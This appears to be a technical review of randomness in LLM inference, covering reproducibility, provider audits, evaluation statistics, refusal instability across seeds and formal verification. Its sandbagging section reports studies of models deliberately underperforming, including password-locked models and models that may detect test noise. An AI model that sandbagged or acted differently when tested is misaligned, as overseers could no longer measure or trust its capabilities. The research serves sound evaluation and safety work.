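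Models that write out long chains of reasoning are especially sensitive to changes in batch size and hardware. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested 12 combinations of batch size, processor type and number of processors. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens.

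Average scores can hide changes in individual outputs. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. Its written solution changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

### The price of repeatable answers

The direct remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this prevents the software from choosing the fastest method for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab's version increased running time by 61.5%. LMSYS reduced the average increase to 34% in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, but still recommended the setting mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

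The slowdown can be much greater on a shared server. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower arithmetic, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

Three systems from 2026, including LLM-42 and CoRun, avoid most of this slowdown. Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in blocks of fixed size, and redoes any that differ. It checks only the requests that need repeatable answers. CoRun processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to the same size, so the software always adds numbers in the same order. In one test, generating a token for each of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-independent arithmetic,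 and 32.6 with CoRun.

Many fast routines give the same result in any batch. Results vary because the software chooses different routines, so Detent fixes the choice in advance. On two large models, Detent's typical time per token was 8–11% longer than with standard software. The deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, took 2.4 to 5.7 times as long as Detent. However, the best choice of routines depends on the traffic. In the worst case, handling one kind of traffic with settings chosen for another took more than four times as long as handling it with settings chosen for that traffic.

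These guarantees hold only for one combination of hardware and software. Different generations of Nvidia processors round differently inside their matrix units, in ways Nvidia has not documented, and the software selects different routines for each generation. Yuan and colleagues reduce the problem by calculating with 32 bits instead of 16. The rounding differences then rarely change a token, and fewer than 3.4% of problems gave diverging answers.

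Cooper and colleagues remove the differences from the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic. Their method fixes the order of addition and uses only operations whose rounding a published standard specifies exactly. In seven test calculations, its results matched bit for bit on three types of processor, whereas none of the seven matched on all three with Yuan and colleagues' method. Cooper and colleagues' method was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast. It covers only the linear layers, so complete answers could still differ.

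### Research that uses model outputs

Social scientists now use language models to label large collections of text and then analyze the labels statistically. In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) had models judge the sentiment of corporate filings and examined how variation in the labels affected regressions that used them. They conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible with commercial online services, and that researchers should treat model outputs as draws from a distribution rather than fixed measurements. They propose a reporting standard for articles and their accompanying data and code, with guidance for authors and journals' data editors.

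Suppose a researcher uses a model to label filings as optimistic or pessimistic, then compares stock returns after each kind. The two kinds are equally common, and the model mislabels a random 5% of each. Each labeled group then contains 5% of the wrong kind, so the measured difference in returns is on average 10% too small. A second run would mislabel different filings and give a slightly different estimate.

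Non-random errors can do more damage than random ones. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) shows that the choice of measurement can reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. Making the model deterministic would not fix this, because it would produce the same wrong labels every time. The paper counts a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, even if individual outputs differ.

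*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) also argues for ε-reproducibility, a looser standard than exact repetition. Insisting on identical outputs would rule out the best models and many large projects. Economic historians have also long relied on data that research assistants extracted by hand.

### Differences between training runs

Training can magnify small differences too, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. The seed typically determines the starting weights, the order of the examples and any injected noise, such as dropout. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* found that changing even a single bit in the starting weights produced very different final weights. It also found that different sources of randomness made the finished networks vary by similar amounts.

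Training randomness can also affect how people understand a model. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) found that explanations of a French news classifier's decisions depended on randomness in its training. An auditor who studies one trained copy may therefore draw conclusions that don't apply to another.

Engineers can make training repeatable if they control the seeds and the arithmetic. LMSYS reports two reinforcement learning runs with identical results throughout. In this kind of training, one program usually generates the model's answers and another updates its weights, and rounding can make the two programs compute different probabilities for the same token.

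That disagreement can harm training. Xin and colleagues used a training recipe already known to fail in bfloat16. With standard software, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. When both programs used exactly the same arithmetic, training remained stable and the reward reached 0.843. The comparison had only one run of each kind, but it gives no sign that incidental noise makes training more robust.

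### Checking a provider by repeating its work

Customers of an online service can't see which model produced an answer. A provider might save money by storing the weights with only 4 bits each, or might run the right model incorrectly. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, where some companies' versions matched a reference version only 61–72% of the time on a rough measure of tool use.

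An auditor who has the weights can repeat the computation. If the arithmetic is fully deterministic, any mismatch means the computation departed from the declared setup. Otherwise, the auditor has to decide which mismatches rounding could explain. DiFR provides a method for doing this.

1. The provider and the auditor use the same seed, so both add the same random numbers to the tokens' scores.
2. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model on the prompt and the provider's answer together. Because the whole text already exists, the model can process its tokens in parallel, often three to five times as fast as generating them.
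3. At each position, the auditor finds the token with the highest total score and subtracts the total of the token that the provider returned. If they are the same token, the gap is zero.
4. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest.

Suppose the highest total is 7.31. If the provider's token has a total of 7.30, rounding could easily explain the choice. If its total is 4.20, the gap is 3.11, which suggests a different model, setting or seed.

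In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit version almost perfectly. The method is this sensitive because it uses a shared seed. Without one, a model can produce many plausible answers to the same prompt, which gives a dishonest provider more freedom to depart from the declared setup.

Tolerating rounding differences can make small deviations from the agreed setup harder to detect. When the honest runs came from two types of processor, their gaps varied more, and the method had difficulty distinguishing a Qwen model running at temperature 1.1 from one running at 1.0.

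A second version of DiFR compares compressed records of the model's activations. It can detect a 4-bit model from two tokens, but the provider must send extra data, and the records do not prove that the provider sampled the tokens correctly. Cryptographic proofs of the computation would avoid the need for tolerance, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a seven-billion-parameter model.

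Deterministic systems allow the simpler audit. With Detent, anyone who has the same model, hardware, software and settings can check an answer bit for bit. Another 2026 method, Hawkeye, imitates the arithmetic of Nvidia's matrix units on an ordinary processor, so the auditor doesn't need matching hardware. Cooper and colleagues describe it as about ten times slower. All of these checks require the model's weights, so for a closed model, only the provider or an auditor it trusts can run them.

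### What a logged seed restores

A logged seed can restore injected pseudo-random noise exactly, but only if each random number is used in the same place as before. On a shared server, software may assign random numbers by position in the batch, so another user's request can change which numbers a prompt receives. CoRun ties the random numbers to the request instead, and SGLang's deterministic mode offers a separate seed for each request. But Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded answers changed when another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

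Detent allows only one kind of seeded sampling and also controls the arithmetic. With these restrictions, all 512 sampled answers from each of three models replayed bit for bit in different batches. The answers were sampled at temperature 1, so the sampling was fully random to a user. This method reduced throughput by 8–16% compared with standard software.

Reusing the seed alone does not reproduce incidental variation. To repeat a result exactly, an engineer also needs the same weights, software and type of processor, and arithmetic whose results don't depend on how inputs are batched. Saving the original output records what the system produced, but doesn't let anyone independently check how it was produced.

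The effect of rounding differences depends on the defense. Replaying a smoothed classifier with its logged seed recreates the same noisy copies, and rounding can change the labels only of copies that are almost tied between two classes, so a vote that was not close would come out the same. If a defense uses a single noisy copy, a change in that copy's label changes the answer.

A seed is also useful to an attacker. DiffPure, for example, lost most of its robustness against an attacker who knew all its noise in advance. An operator can reduce this risk by using a new, unpredictable seed for every request and giving it to the auditor only after the system answers. The operator should also commit to the seed beforehand, for instance by publishing its cryptographic fingerprint. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could try many seeds afterwards and report one that makes an altered answer look legitimate.

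## How does randomness affect tests of capability and safety?

An auditor can use a logged seed to replay one run of a system, but that run doesn't show how the system would perform with other seeds. A score from a single run can be several points too high or too low by chance, and a single refusal doesn't show that a model will refuse the same request again.

### Two sources of error in a score

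Suppose a language model answers 500 test questions. Its score depends partly on which questions the testers happened to choose, and partly on which answers the model happened to sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. Let x be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly, n the number of questions and K the number of answers to each. The standard error, or the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

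√(Var(x)/n) from the choice of questions, and

√(A/(nK)) from repeated answers,

where Var(x) is the variance of x across questions and A is the average of x(1 − x). The squares of the two errors add up to the square of the total error. More questions reduce both errors, while more answers to the same questions reduce only the second. If testers care only about these particular questions, the first error doesn't matter.

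In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from impossible (x = 0) to certain (x = 1), which gives Var(x) = 1/12 and A = 1/6. With 500 questions, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Answers per question | One model, these questions only | One model, all questions of this kind | Gap between two models, different questions | Gap between two models, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
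| 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

If testers can get new questions, adding them reduces error more than repeating the old ones. Asking 5,000 questions once each takes as many answers as asking 500 questions ten times each, but the error in one model's score is 0.7 points with 5,000 questions and 1.4 points with 500.

The last column shows the benefit of a paired comparison, in which both models answer the same questions and the tester analyzes the difference on each one. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the luck in choosing questions cancels out. The variance of the gap falls by 2·Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where the covariance measures how much the two models tend to do well on the same questions. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5. Pairing doesn't remove the randomness of the answers, so it helps more when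 the tester also runs each question several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparisons can sometimes detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can.

Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. With the randomness of the answers averaged away, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap at the usual 5% significance level requires (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/12)/0.03², or about 727 questions. Miller reports 969 because of a mistake in subtracting the covariance.

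These formulas assume that the questions are independent. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the simple estimate.

### How much identical runs differ

Variation between runs matters especially for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated checks for the fixes. They combined each model with two control programs and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

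The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation for any model. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agents then pursued different solutions.

Many published improvements are no larger than these differences. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement 80% of the time requires 2 × (2.8 × 1.5/2)², or about 9 runs of each agent. A 1-point improvement requires about 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same figures from Bjarnason and colleagues' analysis. These run counts account only for variation between runs, so an agent that is reliably better on these 500 problems might not be better on others.

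Individual results can change even when the average stays steady, as they did for the Qwen model that Xin and colleagues tested at different server loads. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two identical runs of a coding model at temperature zero, and 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. If changes in either direction are equally likely, they mostly cancel out, and the overall score typically moves by only about one point. Scores on small groups of tasks can change much more. With another model, the score on one software project fell from 60% to 25%.

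*AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. On one long office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

An average score doesn't show how much an agent's results vary between attempts. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of problems per attempt on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure is relevant if someone can check the results and keep the best, and the 15.5% figure is relevant if every attempt has to work.

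### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If a system fails in 1% of uses, 100 independent trials have a 37% chance of missing the failure. A tester needs about 300 trials without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. In general, the number of trials needed without a failure is about three divided by the failure rate the tester wants to rule out.

A failure rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble actual use. Repeating one prompt 300 times gives little evidence about how the system handles other prompts, and the same is true of using ordinary prompts to test for attacks.

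The usual standard-error formula doesn't work here because it gives a standard error of zero when a test has no failures. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that such formulas usually make error bars much too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly could easily have a true accuracy of 90%.

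In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that a small test has not yet produced. They use the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible output, including those it almost never gives.

1. For each test prompt, find the probability p of the unwanted output. For one specific sentence, this is the product of the model's probabilities for its tokens, so the tester can calculate it without waiting for the sentence to appear.
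2. Take the ten prompts with the highest p.
3. Convert each p to the score −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such prompts are.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose one prompt in a hundred has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in a thousand has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The straight line implies that it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst prompt in 10,000 should therefore have a p of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values from many distributions follow one of a few standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

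Tests of the Gumbel method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from a sample of 100 to 1,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

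Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key terms. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts are useful as a warning, but they do not bound the failure rate. They are based on ten prompts and assume that future prompts will be of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most a thousand, while popular models receive billions of requests.

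### Refusals that change with the seed

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful requests, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table shows the share of requests for which the label changed at least once.

| Model | Five seeds, temperature 0 | Five seeds, temperature 1 | All 20 settings |
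|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Not every change is a safety failure. Counting partial help as a refusal lowers the average across all settings from 24.9% to 11.4%. Refusals varied by far the most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm.

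Some of the variation also came from the labeling. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but Claude labeled those answers inconsistently for 9 of the requests. Larsen had left Claude at its default temperature of 1, so the labeling was also random.

Larsen argues that different seeds could lead evaluators to contradictory conclusions about the same model. That seems unlikely for overall refusal rates. If a model refuses about 80% of 876 requests, the standard error of that rate is at most 1.4 percentage points, even with only one response sampled per request. The problem mainly affects conclusions about individual requests.

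For safety tests, Larsen recommends at least three samples per request. With Llama, three samples matched the majority label of all 20 answers 95% of the time. But matching the majority label can be the wrong goal. If a model gives harmful help in 3 answers out of 20, the majority label is "refusal", and three samples would miss the harmful answers 61% of the time. It would take 19 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

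As with other random defenses, an attacker can also keep asking, and a single success may be enough. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 answers gave full help. Larsen estimates that for 69% of these, an attacker would need no more than five attempts on average. All four models are small, and the requests contained no jailbreaks, so the figures may be quite different for larger models or determined attackers.

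### Using noise to find hidden abilities

Noise can also help testers detect "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms and so could look harmless when it is dangerous. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice and colleagues (2024) propose adding noise to a model's weights as a test, because the noise can disrupt the underperformance.

Researchers added noise to models at 100 strengths, with five random draws at each, and divided each model's best score by its score without noise. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for ordinary models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models told to answer badly. In a more realistic test, Mistral Large was given a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It solved about two thirds of 30 problems without noise, and all 30 with some draws of the noise.

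Noise can produce a high ratio without recovering an ability. A model that deliberately avoids the right answer can score 5% on a four-choice test. If noise reduced it to guessing, its score would rise to 25%, for a ratio of 5. Testers should therefore also check that the noisy score is well above chance. The arithmetic result is more convincing because guessing would hardly ever solve such problems.

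Later tests were less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic in which one team trained some models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify them. The researchers tried weight noise after the exercise. It raised the underperforming models' scores only sometimes, and much less than it had for models simply told to do badly. It also raised some scores of models that were not underperforming, and it took many runs.

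Training on a single correct example of a task worked better and restored full performance on that task in every sandbagging model. But the training also improved some honest models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

*Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* reports a similar pattern for noise added to a model's activations. The noise helped with simple arithmetic when the prompt told the model to make mistakes. With a password-locked mathematics model, it did not help at temperature 0 and helped only slightly at temperature 1. The post describes the overall results as "lukewarm" but the approach as worth developing.

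A capable model might also notice that it is being tested. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that added noise while a model processed one of two sentences, then asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. All eight models could identify it with about 80% accuracy or better, and most reached 100% at some noise strengths. Some could do this with noise too weak to stop them answering simple questions. The experiment did not involve weight noise or sandbagging, but it suggests a model could learn to behave differently when it detects noise.

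### Is a deterministic system easier to test?

A fully deterministic system is easier to debug. Once a tester finds a failure, anyone with the same setup can reproduce it and check whether a fix worked. Testers also need to run an exact input only once to learn how the system responds to it.

A single answer at temperature zero doesn't show how close a model is to failing. Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no", each a single token, and "yes" would be harmful. At temperature zero, it answers "no" whether the probability of "yes" is 1% or 49%. At 49%, a slight change to the prompt or an update to the model could easily reverse the answer. Sampling 100 answers at temperature 1 would clearly distinguish the two cases.

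Removing the randomness doesn't necessarily make a score more precise. In Miller's example with 500 questions, a model at temperature zero correctly answers every question it had a better than even chance of getting right when sampled, and gets the others wrong. The standard error is 2.2 points, the same as for one sampled answer per question. Sampling ten answers per question would reduce it to 1.4 points, but repeating the deterministic answers wouldn't reduce it at all.

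Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variation, because doing so can also change what the test measures. If a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from one third to 1, its average score is 67% with sampling and 75% at temperature zero. For one of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents, the score instead fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature zero.

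Testers can get this extra information even if the system is deterministic in use. They can read the next-token probabilities, if they have access to them, or sample answers during testing and then run separate tests at the temperature users will get. Determinism doesn't reduce the number of different prompts a test needs. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 randomly chosen user prompts with no failures, whether or not the system always gives the same answer to each prompt.

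## Can a system with random parts be formally verified?

Formal verification can rule out failures on inputs that nobody tested, and engineers can now apply it to many deterministic networks. Proofs are still possible when a system contains noise, but the noise limits what engineers can prove and usually adds work.

### Proving a property of a deterministic network

To verify a network f, an engineer specifies a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs. X might contain every picture within 2/255 of a given photograph, and S every list of scores in which a wrong class has the highest score. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the verification problem as showing that f(x) is outside S for every x in X.

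Most verification tools use bound propagation, which calculates limits on the numbers in each layer from the limits on the previous layer. The difficulty comes from activation functions such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a network receives an input x between −1 and 1, computes h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and returns y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. An engineer wants to prove that y is always positive.

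1. **Intervals.** Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at least −0.5. This is correct but too loose, because no x makes h₁ and h₂ both equal 1.
2. **Linear bounds.** On this range, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every x, so y is at least 0.5, which proves the property.
3. **Branching.** If linear bounds are still too loose, the engineer can split the problem into cases. When x is at least 0, h₂ is 0 and y is at least 0.5. The same holds for h₁ when x is negative.

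Branch and bound repeats the splitting until every case has a proof or one contains a counterexample. Some tools use zonotopes in place of linear bounds. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that a zonotope is the set of points reachable from a center by moving limited distances along fixed directions. Several values can share a direction, so the zonotope also records how they vary together. In constraint solving, the engineer writes the network as equations and either-or choices, and a solver searches for an input that satisfies them all and leads to an unsafe output.

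Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. In practice, most ReLUs stay active or stay inactive for the whole input set, so a verifier doesn't need to check both cases for them.

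### What recent verifiers can handle

The Reluplex tests used small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Some of those proofs took days, and others never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 of these problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

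The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them by proving the property or finding a counterexample. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. The table shows some of the winner's results.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
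| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| VGG-16, for ImageNet pictures | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Image networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |

Size is not the main difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, while the transformer problems allow every pixel to change by one brightness step. Transformers also contain operations more complicated than ReLUs.

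Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this may be weak evidence that the tool works. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every problem with a known counterexample, so a tool that always reported a proof would also have scored 200. On other benchmarks, 10 of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

Language models are much harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a method that can only query a model would, in the worst case, have to try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. Methods that look inside the model can do better, but *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It does not verify the model's answers.

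### What noise changes

Suppose a system's score is its input x plus normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the score must exceed 0.2. Without noise, the lowest score is 0.4, so the score is always high enough. With noise, the worst case is x = 0.4, where the score is too low if the noise is −0.2 or less. That is two standard deviations below the mean, so the score is high enough with probability 0.977. The system therefore meets a 95% requirement but not a 99% one. It can't guarantee a score above 0.2, because the noise has no lower limit.

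When the input can vary as well, the engineer has to choose between two kinds of requirement:

- **Per input:** for each input in the set, a fresh draw of the noise gives a safe output with probability at least 0.99.
- **Per draw:** with probability at least 0.99, a draw gives safe outputs for all the inputs in the set.

The per-draw requirement is stricter, and it is appropriate when an attacker can see the noise before choosing the input. In the example, both probabilities are 0.977, because 0.4 is the worst input for every value of the noise. They can also differ greatly. In the matching-pennies example, the two classifiers fail under different changes, so the system is right at least half the time for any one change. But neither classifier withstands every change, so the per-draw probability is zero.

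### Treating the noise as an attacker

If the noise has fixed limits, the engineer can treat it as another input that an attacker controls, and an ordinary verifier then covers every value the noise can take. If the noise in the example always stays within ±0.15, the lowest possible score is 0.25, so the property holds with certainty even though the system draws fresh noise each time. Some tools, including NNV, can verify networks whose weights vary within limits, so the approach also works for some noise inside a network.

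The proof can fail because it ignores how unlikely the worst values are. If the limits are ±0.3, the lowest score is 0.1 and the proof fails, although only about 2% of draws cause a problem at the worst input.

This matters much more for pictures. Noise with σ = 0.25 moves about a third of all pixel values by more than 64 brightness steps, while the competition's CIFAR-10 problems allow changes of between one and eight steps. An attacker who could choose changes that large for every pixel could easily turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Random noise almost never does that, but a proof that covers all possible noise has to allow for it.

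### Fixing the draws

The engineer can also draw the noise once, store it and verify the resulting deterministic system. In the example, a stored value of −0.05 gives a lowest score of 0.35, so the property always holds. About one draw in 44 would be too low, but the verifier would detect this and the engineer could draw again.

A defense that takes a vote needs several stored draws, which makes the system larger. Ahmadi and colleagues, for instance, replaced a random defense with a vote of 11 fixed networks. If a verifier can't determine whether 20 of the ReLUs in each network are active, one network leaves up to 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. Verifying all 11 together could involve 2²²⁰ cases, or about 10⁶⁶.

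Verifying the networks separately takes less computation. If at least six of the 11 provably give the right label for every input in the set, the vote must be right. This takes 11 ordinary proofs, but it can fail to certify a system whose vote is always right if different networks make mistakes on different inputs. Engineers can also state the property of the whole vote directly, because the competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows several networks in one problem.

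Certificates that depend on sampling can also use stored random draws. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, with enough stored draws, the median radius is usually about as accurate as the original random procedure.

If a system's random draws are stored and reused, a proof about it holds with certainty, whether or not an attacker knows the draws. But the proof applies only to the system with those draws. A defense such as DiffPure gets much of its robustness from unpredictable noise, so fixing the noise might leave little robustness to prove.

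### Bounding the probability

If the system has to keep drawing fresh noise, an engineer can try to calculate how often it is safe. A table of the bell curve is enough for x plus noise, but a neural network again requires bounds and branching.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) extends branch and bound to this problem. Suppose z is drawn at random from a standard bell curve, and the property is that f(z) = 1 − max(0, z) is positive. Limiting z to values between −3 and 3 keeps the range finite and covers 99.7% of draws.

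1. On this range, the ReLU is never above the line (z + 3)/2. So f is at least −0.5 − z/2, which is positive when z is below −1. The property therefore holds with probability at least 16%.
2. The ReLU is never below 0, so f is at most 1. This gives an upper bound of 100%, which tells the engineer nothing.
3. Split the problem at z = 0. For negative z, f equals 1 and is always positive, which accounts for 50% of draws. For the rest, f equals 1 − z, which is positive until z reaches 1. That adds 34%.

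The total is 84%, so the network meets an 80% requirement and fails a 90% one. At each step, BaB-prob splits the case with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method never accepts a false statement and eventually confirms every true one for ReLU networks. They report that it consistently beat earlier methods on problems with medium to large numbers of inputs. For noise that doesn't follow a bell curve, they suggest finding each case's probability by numerical integration or sampling, but with sampling the result is only an estimate.

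*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space instead of the ReLUs. The method looks for regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe regions is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe regions is an upper bound.

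Both methods start from one known distribution of inputs, such as noisy copies of a single photograph. If an attacker can also alter the photograph, the bound has to hold for every altered version within the attacker's budget.

### Bayesian networks and dropout

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number, and it draws new weights each time it runs. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) calculates a lower bound on the probability that the network is safe for any one draw of weights.

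Their method picks a box, meaning a range for every weight, and uses bound propagation to check that all weights in the box are safe for all inputs in the set. It then adds up the probabilities of non-overlapping safe boxes. We can treat the noise in the earlier example as a random weight. The range from −0.1 to 0.1 is safe and contains 68% of draws. The range from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 16%, and −0.19 to −0.1 adds 13%. This gives a lower bound of 97%, and more boxes would bring it closer to the true 97.7%.

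With many weights, the boxes need to be wide. A box that extends two standard deviations each way contains 95% of draws for one weight, but only a fraction of about 10⁻²⁰ of draws for 1,000 independent weights. To contain 94% of those draws, it must extend four standard deviations each way. Wider boxes make the bounds looser, so the method works best when the weights vary little. Wicker and colleagues obtained guarantees for networks with millions of parameters.

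In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) consider a broader class of probabilistic requirements, which can combine a worst-case input with random noise in the network. They start from the worst result an attacker could cause and relax the rule that each layer's output must match the next layer's input, penalizing mismatches instead. The penalty can be based on any function of the activations, and every such function gives a valid bound on the worst result. The best function gives the exact answer, but finding it is generally impractical.

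For a Bayesian network that reads handwritten digits, their method raised the provable accuracy under attack from 60.2% to 74.6%. They also tested whether the confidence of a CIFAR-10 network that leaves dropout on at run time could be used to tell CIFAR-10 pictures from unfamiliar ones under attack. The provable score rose from 0% to 29%. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure, so the proof did not show that the network was better than chance.

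When the noise has a limited number of possible values, an engineer can verify the system for each one. Xie and colleagues' resizing defense can produce 12,528 versions of each picture. If a verifier proved that 99% of them resist every allowed change, a random draw would have at least a 99% chance of resisting any such change. But at 100 seconds per proof, checking a single picture would take about two weeks.

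### Settling for a statistical guarantee

Sampling doesn't require analyzing the network's internals. An engineer can run the system many times on a fixed input and calculate a lower bound on how often it is safe. But the bound applies only to that input, and an attacker can choose a different one.

The randomized smoothing theorem extends a result for one picture to every nearby picture. Because it limits how far the share of correctly labeled noisy copies can fall, it also gives a per-input guarantee for a system that uses only one noisy copy. That guarantee does not cover an attacker who knows which noise was drawn.

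Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and its successor n2v, offer statistical guarantees for networks and input sets too large for their exact methods. They use conformal prediction, which uses a sample of past results to set limits on future ones.

Sampling is riskier when no theorem connects the samples to the rest of the input set. Another entrant, SobolBox, searches for failures among sampled inputs and reports a property as true if the search suggests that none exist. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but not guaranteed. It answered all 21 problems about image generators and got two wrong.

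### Exact proofs compared with smoothing

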